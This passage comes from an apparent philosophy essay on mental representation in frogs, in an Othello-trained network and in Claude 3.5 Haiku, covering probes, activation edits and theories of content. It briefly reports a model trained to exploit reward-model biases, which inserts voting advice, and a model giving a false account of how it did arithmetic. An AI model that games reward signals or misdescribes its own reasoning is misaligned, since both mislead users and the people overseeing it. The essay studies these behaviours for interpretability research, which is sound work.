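The makers' intentions therefore aren't enough to determine what a structure represents. A programmer may intend a data structure in a bridge-playing program to represent the opponent's hand. But if the program doesn't work, Cummins says, the structure strictly speaking doesn't represent the hand, and the fault may lie in the procedures that use it.

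A single cell in the frog's eye has too little structure to model much. But the cells together form a kind of map, because different cells fire depending on where the object is, and the frog turns towards that place. On an account like Cummins's, there is a stronger case that the frog represents where its prey is than that it represents what its prey is.

The account's weakness is that matching structures are easy to find. Like Levesque's rulebook, the adding machine can also be read as a multiplier. Shea calls the mere existence of such a match an "extremely undemanding condition". Cummins accepts that one model may fit several systems, and he thinks that asking which of them it "really" represents is a misunderstanding. His account therefore supports the representation claim but not the determinacy claim.

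A stricter account would also require the system to exploit the match. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, explains why this matters by distinguishing why a compass needle's position carries information about north (it covaries with magnetic north) from how the compass serves as a representation (people use it to find their way). Someone could explain the first without having any idea about the second. Ramsey thinks philosophers have concentrated on questions of the first kind and neglected what a representation *does* inside a system that has no little person to read it.

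Ramsey calls this the "job description challenge". If a biologist claims to have found a pump in some organ, but all it does is absorb a chemical, then it isn't a pump and sounds more like a sponge. Likewise, he sees no reason to call a state a representation if its only job is to pass on an effect, as a "mere causal relay". By that standard, the frog's detector looks like a trigger, because the cell fires when something small and dark goes by, and the frog then snaps.

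Ramsey thinks maps and models can meet the challenge. Lee and Calder's main example is the rat, which has cells that fire when it is at particular places. The strength of the connections between these cells corresponds to distances in the rat's surroundings, so the connections form a map that the rat can use to plan a route before it sets off. The map helps the rat only because it matches the surroundings, so the map's content is relevant to what the map does.

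Marco Facchin objects that some improved triggers meet the same conditions. The metal strip in a thermostat, for example, bends in step with the temperature, and the thermostat depends on that match. Lee and Calder reply that the kind of map a rat uses has a much richer structure, and that the difference may be one of degree. They would also accept that a few sophisticated triggers are representations. That seems reasonable, but it means there may be no definite boundary between relays and representations. Ramsey's own standard is also loose, since he admits that it depends partly on a "judgment call" about what we would ordinarily recognise as representing.

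Shea thinks philosophers have spent too much time trading intuitions about the frog. He proposes starting with a task that a system performs and asking which relations between its internal states and the world explain its success. The relation may be covariation in one system and matching structure in another, so there may be no single theory of content.

He describes a machine that takes two groups of shapes and combines them. Suppose one group has 2 shapes with a total area of 6, and the other has 3 shapes with a total area of 9. The machine cuts each shape in the first group into 3 parts and each shape in the second into 2, which gives 6 parts on each side. It then joins each part from one side to a part from the other, producing 6 shapes with a total area of 15. The machine has multiplied the numbers of shapes and added their areas. It is an adder if a printer uses it to estimate ink,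 and a multiplier if a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply.

This explains better than Cummins does how a state could have one content rather than another, because the task favours one reading. But somebody still has to specify the task. The content in this example looks derived from the printer's and teacher's own purposes, as Dennett argued about a vending machine that works with two countries' coins. For the frog, the task might come from evolution, but then we face the earlier choice again. The signal is about food if the task is feeding, and about small moving targets if the task is hitting them.

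### Whether the frog's signal has any content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think this effort is misplaced. They accept that evolution gave the frog cells that track flies and guide its tongue, but deny that these cells represent flies. Mann and Pain quote their view that basic minds "target, but do not contentfully represent" objects. A state can have the function of guiding a response without having the function of representing how things are. Covariation isn't content, and they argue that adding a biological function doesn't make it content. They call this the hard problem of content, and they think content arises only with social practices, such as making claims.

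They require a state with content to be capable of being true or false, and to present its object in a particular way. Ramsey illustrates the second requirement with someone who believes that John Wayne was an actor but doesn't believe that Marion Morrison was, although both names refer to the same man.

Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory already meets the first requirement. The frog's visual system and its snapping reflex evolved together, and on her theory this determines what the signal is *supposed* to correspond to, so content is not covariation with a function added. When a shadow makes the frog snap, the signal is false, and this explains why the frog gets nothing to eat. They reject the second requirement because Millikan can explain cases like John Wayne's without it. They suspect that the dispute may be partly verbal, since both sides agree about how the frog works.

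The reply shows that evolution can provide a standard of success and failure, but we can apply that standard only if we already know what the signal is supposed to correspond to. If Neander is right that the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", it isn't obvious that a small moving shadow makes it false. So the argument that the frog's signal can be in error is no stronger than Millikan's answer to the problem of indeterminacy.

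John Haugeland made a related point with an imaginary species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies, many of which are poisonous. The birds also avoid butterflies with a rare pattern of red and green stripes, although these are generally edible. Haugeland argued that we can't say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because only the way normal birds respond could make yellow the target, and they respond to both. He thought that genuine representation requires a commitment to objects that behave consistently and that one can check in more than one way. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might rest on functions, including ones that come from learning.

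A machine that passes the Turing test might have content even if Hutto and Myin are right that frogs don't. Conversation is a social practice, so a machine that took part in it fully might meet their requirements for content.

### Four criteria for content

Following Paweł Gładziejewski, Lee and Calder count a state as a representation if it guides action, can be used when its subject is absent, lets the system detect errors, and matches its subject in structure. They allow that there may be other ways to represent. Most of the theories discussed above require only that error be *possible*, not that the system detect it.

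To see what these criteria involve in conversation, suppose a judge tells a machine that a village's bakery is north of the church and its school is the same distance east of the church. Twenty messages later, the judge asks which way to walk from the bakery to the school. The answer is south-east.

The most widely shared criterion is that the system must use the representation. Dretske requires that a representation help to cause behaviour, Millikan defines content through the consumer, and Ramsey's challenge concerns the job a state does. Fodor is the exception, because on his theory content depends only on what causes the state. By the criterion of use, whatever holds the layout of the village in the machine must affect its answer. A state that covaried perfectly with talk of bakeries but affected no reply would not meet the criterion, and finding that out takes interventions as well as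 probes.

Every theory of content has to allow for error, and Dretske, Fodor and Millikan designed theirs partly to do so. A machine that had wrongly placed the school west of the church would say "south-west", and would also say that the church was east of the school. These mistakes are consistent with each other, as they would be if they came from one false picture of the village. A machine that could also detect its errors would revise both answers when the judge corrected it.

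Fodor, like Lee and Calder, thinks it matters that a representation can stand in for something absent. When talk of a friend's childhood dog reminds someone of a childhood cat, they think of a cat that isn't there, and they aren't making a mistake. The frog's convexity detector does this poorly. It stops responding to a passing object once the object has gone, and a tenth of a second of darkness ends its response to an object that has stopped in view. Some of the edge detectors do better, staying faintly active for at least a minute in the dark after an edge has been in view. The village was never present to the machine. The transcript preserves the judge's sentences, but to answer questions whose answers nobody has typed, the machine would need something that stands in for the layout those sentences describe.

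Cummins, Ramsey, and Lee and Calder give most weight to exploited structure. Shea counts it as one useful relation among several, and Millikan sometimes describes her own theory in similar terms. In the machine, the relations among the states for the three buildings would match the buildings' positions, and the machine would work out "south-east" from those relations. The same states would also fit any other village with that layout, so even a machine that met all four criteria could leave the determinacy claim unsettled. But if an engineer changed the bakery's state to place the bakery south of the church, the answer should become "north-east", and the machine's other answers about the bakery should change to match. If the machine had only stored a separate direction for each pair of buildings, changing one direction would leave the others unchanged.

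## A network trained on Othello moves

In the thought experiment, an engineer changes a bakery's location inside a machine and checks the machine's directions. Researchers have run this kind of test on a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on written records of games, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They wanted to know whether such a network only memorises "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, or also forms an internal model of the game.

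In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A game record lists only the squares where the players put their discs, such as C5. It leaves out the discs' current colours, which depend on every flip so far and determine which moves are legal.

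### Predicting moves without a board

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its inputs and predictions use 60 symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. The network passes the record through eight layers of calculation, and each layer produces 512 numbers, called *activations*, for every move.

Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games that a program had generated from random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second copy, trained on about 140,000 games between expert players, had an error rate of 5.17%.

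Memorised games can't explain the first result. Black has four possible opening moves, and the researchers removed every game that began with one of them, C5, from the training data. The retrained network's error rate was still only 0.02%. This experiment doesn't show what the network uses instead of memorised games.

### Reading the discs with probes

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. Li and colleagues trained each probe to tell whether one square was black, white or empty. They gave it activations from many positions along with the correct answers, which a simple program can work out from the moves, and then tested it on positions they had not used in training.

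The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Even a network with random settings preserves some information about the moves, and a flexible probe can work out part of the answer by itself, so the gap between the two figures reflects what the network learned.

These probes were small neural networks. A simpler *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. It can do little calculation, so when it succeeds, the information must already be in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty never got below 20% error.

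In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and found that a linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly. This coding suits the network's task because the same rules then apply to both players. Earlier linear probes did worse because they were trained to label discs black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a probe with fixed weights can't make that switch. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe works even on a network with a single layer.

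### Editing a disc

A successful probe shows only covariation, so both teams also tried an **intervention**, changing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match.

Suppose Black opens at C5 and flips the disc on D5. The left-hand diagram shows the centre of the board, with X for black, O for white, and an asterisk for each of White's legal moves. The right-hand diagram shows the position with D5 white instead.

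```
     After C5             With D5 edited

     3 4 5 6                 3 4 5 6
 B   . . . .             B   . . * .
 C   . * X *             C   . * X .
 D   . X X .             D   * X O .
 E   . O X *             E   . O X *
 F   . . . .             F   . . * .
```

No legal game can produce the board on the right, because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white. But the rules still determine White's legal moves on it. C6 is no longer legal, and B5, D3 and F5 become legal. A network that used its record of D5 to choose moves should change its predictions in just this way after the edit.

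Li and colleagues made such edits by adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe reported the new colour. They repeated the adjustment in later layers, which would otherwise have drawn on unedited information. Nanda and colleagues used simple addition:

```
x' = x + αv
```

Here x is the list of 512 activations, v is the direction that the linear probe associates with a state such as "D5 is mine", and α sets how far the edit moves x along v. Both teams then counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out, given the legal moves on the edited board.

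| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Errors if predictions had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that it cannot reach | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Each of the first two rows covers 1,000 test cases. The unreachable boards provide stronger evidence because the network could not have learned what to do there from any game in its training data. It must have combined the states of individual squares.

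### Many small rules

Someone who replays a game from its record updates the board after each move. The network can't do this, because it has only eight layers of calculation and a game can last 60 moves. It seems to rely on many local rules instead.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a unit, or "neuron", that an earlier team had studied. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, this neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". That is often right, because a move to A4 may well have trapped the discs below it. But the move may have trapped discs along another line instead, and other neurons then have to correct the error.

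Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, the answers to a short series of questions about the board accounted for over 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. They then switched off neurons that responded to a particular pattern of discs. For squares away from the centre, this cut the probability of the move that the pattern made legal to less than a hundredth of its earlier value in 7.7% of cases. The probability fell that far in only 0.76% of cases when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move.

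Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represents the whole board correctly. Perhaps it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. But editing a disc in that representation still works late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors.

A "bag" of rules like this is compatible with a real model of the board, though people sometimes contrast the two. SHRDLU also used separate routines to keep its database up to date, and the entries could still stand for blocks. Many of the Othello rules take the states of squares as their input, so they are evidence that the network represents the board. They are also evidence against a single general procedure that works the same way on every part of it.

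### Testing whether the board is coherent

A system can make good predictions even if its model of the world is poor. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without representing the grid at all, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

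They therefore proposed two tests. If two different openings lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, a continuation that is legal on only one board should be allowed only after the opening that leads to that board. They applied both tests, each with a perfect score of 1, to the original Othello networks.

| Training games | Same board treated as the same | Differences it draws that are real | Real differences it draws |
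|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Expert games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The second network learned to predict what experts would do, and a player's opening might help predict their later choices even when the board is the same. That may justify some of the network's failures, but not its illegal moves. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with other legal ones chosen at random, it completed only 5% of games without breaking the rules, while the network trained on random games completed 97%.

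The same team trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan. The best one almost always proposed a legal turn, and a probe could read off the taxi's location 99% of the time. Yet in half the tests, the network treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. When the researchers drew the street map implied by its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers.

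A later study raises a doubt about the better Othello network too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) briefly trained networks further on made-up tasks, such as learning labels of 0 or 1 that had been assigned to boards at random. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to any two records that lead to the same board, and treat different boards as distinct. Instead, the Othello networks tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves. The study points out that when a probe can read several things from the same activations, its success doesn't show which one the network uses.

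The edits remove part of this doubt. If the state only listed the legal moves, that would not explain why pushing it along one disc's direction adds some moves and removes others, as the rules require, across a thousand positions. But the further training shows that a network can use the board for the task it learned without being ready to use it for another. To answer a judge's follow-up questions in a Turing test, a system would need to do both.

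### When a probe result shows representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has turned these worries into a set of conditions. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria, each with an experimental test:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe that succeeds on new examples shows this.
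- **Use.** Later layers use that information for the task. If researchers make the information less certain and leave everything else alone, the output should get worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. If researchers correct an error in them, the output should improve.

Harding illustrates the last test with BERT, an early language model. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because an internal state represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing that state to represent a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a full definition of representation.

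They overlap with the four criteria drawn from the frog debate. The Othello network does well on the first, **use**, because editing the disc states changes the moves it predicts. The edits differ from Harding's test in that they replace information instead of blurring it, and the step-by-step adjustment could also disturb other information. But if the edits had scrambled the neighbouring squares, the network would have predicted many more wrong moves than it did.

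**Error** is also possible. After the edit in the diagram, the network represents D5 as white when the record implies that it is black, and its moves should fit a white D5. But the experimenters introduced this error. A more natural test would be to start from one of the network's own illegal moves, look for a disc that the probe reads wrongly, correct it, and see whether the network then makes a legal move.

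Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the network's total probability for illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. They also fed it records containing illegal moves. With probes, they could distinguish these from legal moves, and moves to occupied squares from moves that trap no pieces. This might be the beginning of error detection, but they have not shown that the network uses the information.

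*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's third criterion, which concerns error, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still serve a task well. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, raises the opposite worry, that a language model which predicts text well isn't in error "by its own lights", whatever an outside interpreter thinks of its states. The Othello network is an easier case, because representing a disc wrongly leads it to illegal moves, which its training penalised. Judged by what the training penalised, the mistake is the network's own and not only an observer's reading of it.

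The third criterion, standing in for something **absent**, gets weaker support. The network never receives the board as input, so its disc states do stand in for something absent. But at every turn its input includes all the moves so far, which completely determine the board. The network has to compute the board, but it can do so without storing information that is no longer in its input.

As for **exploited structure**, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that the separate directions for "D5 is mine", "D6 is yours" and so on come from a common scheme, which combines one code for the square with another for whose disc is there. The arrangement of the square codes matches the layout of the board, but the network may not exploit all of that structure. For example, a neuron that handles A4, B4, C4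 and D4 works because those squares are in a line, whether or not their codes are also in a line. The edits are better evidence because they show that the relations among the disc states determine the moves.

### The board or the move lists

Even if the disc states are representations, they might be about move lists rather than a board. In legal play, "D5 is black" is true exactly when the list of moves so far belongs to a certain large class. A sceptic can say that the disc state tracks this class and that the board is only our way of describing the class.

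One reply is that the internal structure doesn't depend on particular symbols. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a version that scrambled the names of the squares. The two sets of probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. They also trained networks on games with different rules, and probes for one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own probes.

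Different networks also converge on similar structures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal states with up to 99% accuracy, without labeling which states belonged together. With enough training games, all seven made errors on fewer than 0.1% of single moves, but their error rates rose to about 3% to 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row.

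These results count against the idea that the network has only learned which symbols tend to follow which. The unreachable boards do too, because no legal move list leads to them, so the edited state as a whole can't stand for a class of legal lists. A sceptic can still describe the network square by square, clumsily but not falsely, by saying that each disc state stands for its own class of lists, even when no list belongs to all of those classes.

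It is also unclear which board the states would be about. A program generated the 20 million games, so nobody placed any discs. At best, the states are about positions in an abstract game, as SHRDLU's entries were about blocks in an imaginary scene. The game also stays the same if we swap its rows and columns. "A4" could name the fourth square of the first row or the first square of the fourth row, and every legal game would remain legal, so the training data don't favour either reading. We choose between the readings by our own convention, which gives the symbols derived content.

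Harding accepts that if researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The Othello experiments are much stronger evidence that the network's activations represent something than that their content is determinate.

### From a closed game to conversation

The case also gives some support to the inference that a system that predicts well has internal structure. The network developed a representation of the board from training on moves alone, without anyone designing one into it. But the network trained on expert games also predicted moves fairly well, and its representation of the board broke down when games departed from familiar sequences of moves. Varied training data and varied tests seem to matter more than high predictive accuracy. And the fact that one network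 developed a representation of the board doesn't prove that every good predictor must develop something similar.

Internal representations are also unusually easy to test for in a network trained on Othello. Each record of moves determines exactly one board, the board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and a short program can compute both the board and its legal moves. Researchers therefore knew what to train their probes on and which moves the network should predict after an edit. Conversation has no comparable set of right answers, because its subject can change at any moment, speakers say things that are vague or false, and many different replies are acceptable.

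Vafa and colleagues tried their tests on language models, using seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of tests. These puzzles were still small enough for the researchers to list every possible seating.

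## The internal states of a conversational language model

Researchers who study a conversational model have no board to check its internal states against, so they first have to work out what those states might be about. They can then straightforwardly apply three of the four criteria for content: use, possible error and standing in for something absent.

### Which models researchers can examine

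The language models that passed Turing tests in San Diego and Finland came from OpenAI and Meta. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its models that passed, so outsiders can't probe or edit them. Meta did publish the weights of LLaMa-3.1, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same kind of experiment on it that Li and colleagues ran on the Othello network.

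In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of Llama-2, an earlier model in the same family. Using probes, Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of cities and landmarks, and the dates of events, from the model's activations, although it had learned only from text. The locations form a recognisable map of the world. The activations therefore covary with places and dates and share some of their structure, but interventions would be needed to show that the model uses the map when it answers questions.

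More detailed evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it arrived at particular answers, then tested their account by editing its activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMa-3.1 are both transformers trained on large amounts of text, so LLaMa-3.1 probably has internal states similar to those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The findings don't prove that it does, still less that every machine that passes the Turing test must have such states.

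### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a "replacement model", a second network that imitates the original using units, called features, that are easier to label. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it, then draw a graph of how features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to an answer. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by editing the original.

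One prompt read "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, but the graph showed intermediate steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together favour "Austin".

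The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

The edits mostly supported this. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

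The researchers then tried to replace Texas with California in the model's internal state. They found features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because it contains no representation of Texas to replace with California. After the edit, the model gave California's capital, so the later steps treated the edited internal state as an answer to "which state?". This is better evidence than if the model had merely started to say "California", and it meets the criterion of use, at least for this question. A stricter test would check whether the same edit also changes answers about the state's governor or coastline, just as moving the bakery in the imaginary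 village should change every answer about the bakery.

The Texas features are a better example of representing something absent from the input than the Othello network's disc states, which that network could compute from its input alone. The Dallas prompt doesn't mention Texas or imply that Dallas is in Texas, so the model had to supply that fact from its training.

### Adding 36 and 59

Levesque's Book B adds one column at a time and carries to the next, but Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by following two paths at once. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gives.

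Lindsey and colleagues call the last-digit features a "lookup table" because the model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. Book B contains the same kind of table. A system can therefore both look things up and represent them, provided that what it looks up is a part it can reuse.

The model reuses this part in many contexts. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature was active again in a table of astronomical observations, for a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. Its content seems to concern the digits, regardless of what they count.

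The researchers also asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the graph showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to do sums in one way and learned to describe doing them in another, by imitating explanations in its training text. A judge in a Turing test who asked the same question would get a false answer that sounded very human.

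### A word that is not yet there

When the researchers asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, so it did not compose the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The edit worked only at the line break.

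These features represent something that isn't in the input or yet in the output, and the model uses them to choose the words leading up to it. But they may represent the word "rabbit" rather than the animal. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model missed some of the plans.

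### States that are wrong

In the Dallas experiment, the experimenters supplied the error. A mistake that the model makes by itself is a better test of whether a state can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found one in the mechanism that determines whether the model answers a question. Features for being unable to answer are active by default. Features for a familiar person or thing suppress them, and the model then gives an answer. In one case, they asked for a paper by a scientist whose name activated the familiarity features. This was enough to suppress the default, so the model named a paper that other people had written.

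Here an internal state that normally occurs when the model knows the answer occurred when it didn't, and the model gave a false reply. Editing these features also produced the mistake, by making the model answer questions to which it didn't know the answer. The state therefore has a function and can fail to perform it. It is less clear whether the state is *about* the model's own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues say that it may only indicate that a name is familiar, in which case it was correct and the later steps relied on it too heavily. The frog's detector raised the same difficulty, since whether its response to a pellet is an error depends on what we take its signal to mean.

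### What carries over from one message to the next

Most of these experiments used a single sentence, but a Turing test depends on what a machine retains during a conversation. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the same feature often stays active across many neighbouring words, and suggest that some features keep a consistent record of the context.

They also examined conversations with a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases favored answers that encourage people to vote. After listing some law schools, the model abruptly changed the subject. In 42% of 50 samples it advised the user to call the emergency services after witnessing a crime, and in 56% it urged the user to vote. Features for the biases of reward models were active here and in every other conversation between a user and the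 assistant. When the researchers suppressed these features, the figures fell to 6% and 0%.

So a state can last through a conversation and affect replies on unrelated subjects. But the trainers deliberately instilled this state, and it is unlike a memory of where a judge said the bakery was.

A method from 2026 might help researchers look for states of that second kind. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. These "activation oracles" can answer questions very different from those they were trained on, and they have uncovered bad behaviour introduced into a model by further training. An oracle could perhaps reveal what a model's states contain about a sister the model mentioned an hour ago. But an oracle this powerful might work out the answer by itself,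 so researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model uses the information.

### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Even in those, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model does. The method takes as given the part of a transformer that moves information between words. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", an important step ran through that part, so the method's graph couldn't show it. Some edits also required unnaturally large changes. To get a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their usual level.

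A label may also be wrong even if a probe seems to confirm it. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones from the activations of an early LLaMA model. The probes did well at first, but some did worse than chance when the researchers added "not" to the statements. They were detecting something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

The successes are therefore best taken as proof that some of a conversational model's answers depend on states that meet the three criteria. They don't establish how many answers do. Because tracing often fails, finding no such states is only weak evidence that they are absent.

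### Memory or representation

A sceptic could accept these cases and still suspect that most of what a language model types comes from memory. Cameron Yetman addresses this suspicion in *Representation in large language models*. He opposes the view that models work entirely by memorisation and "stochastic table look-up", picking at random, with suitable odds, among stored continuations.

Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions:

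- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can make use of that information.
- Using it allows the system to behave reliably towards the thing even when circumstances vary a little.
- The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. It represents the streets to someone who uses it to find their way, because their behaviour depends on the streets and not on the ink. If they used it to soak up spilled milk, they wouldn't be using it as a representation.

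Yetman looks for cases in which models handle inputs they can't have memorised, because a memorised set of answers doesn't cover new inputs, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain 13 × 12. The Othello network, for example, handled an opening that was missing from its training data.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested a GPT model on colours. They showed it sixty examples from one part of the spectrum, each pairing a colour name with the numerical code computers use for that colour, then tested it on colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. They then rotated the whole set of colours, so that every name had a new code but similar colours still had similar codes. The model scored 36% on these pairings, which it was unlikely to have seen before. It seems to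 have relied on how the colours are related.

Yetman concludes that representations are the only plausible alternative to a table. This doesn't follow, because ELIZA isn't a table but represents nothing it talks about. Yetman also denies that flexible behaviour proves that a system has representations. He describes a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route. She may have a map in her head, but she could also get there by trying every road or taking every second right turn.

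Yetman's case therefore depends on experiments that edit internal states. In one of his examples, researchers raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model to ten times its normal level. The model then brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model says, but a mere trigger for the bridge's name might have a similar effect. The swap from Texas to California supports Yetman better. It also fits his modest conclusion that representations drive *some* of a model's behaviour and memorised answers drive some of the rest.

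A model may even move from memorising answers to using a general method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. With much more training it developed a general method, which in effect places the numbers around a circle, and then discarded the memorised answers.

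### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions for representation set by each of the main philosophical theories. For theories based on function, such as Millikan's, they compare training, which keeps weights that reduce prediction errors, to natural selection, which keeps traits that help an animal survive. Unlike mutations, the changes made in training aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter. If a model predicts text better by tracking the world, its states can acquire the function of tracking the world.

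They conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They are much less sure that the models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. A person who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella, close the windows and put off a walk, but a language model's behaviour can change a great deal with the wording of its instructions.

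The San Diego experiment is a good example, although Goldstein and Levinstein don't discuss it. Whether GPT-4.5 answered as a shy young person who likes slang depended on its prompt. If it told a judge that it was tired after work, it presumably didn't believe it had a job.

They suggest two ways to deal with this instability. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with beliefs and desires of its own. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains its different performances, and it sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second suggestion fits a Turing test well, since the model is prompted to convince the judge that it is human.

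The 2026 version of the paper adds a discussion of programs that write software by making a plan, testing the code and revising the plan when the code fails. Their behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals, although users set the goals and, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, each session starts without memory of the last. The lack of memory matters less for a Turing test, which takes place within one session. The paper leaves the question of dispositions open. In an earlier version, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) expected progress to be easier for those who think beliefs are internal representations, because researchers can inspect every number inside a model.

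Claude 3.5 Haiku could represent Texas without wanting anything, so this uncertainty doesn't count against the representation claim. It does matter to people who think that content belongs primarily to beliefs, and that a system has beliefs because of what it does.

### If behaviour is enough for belief

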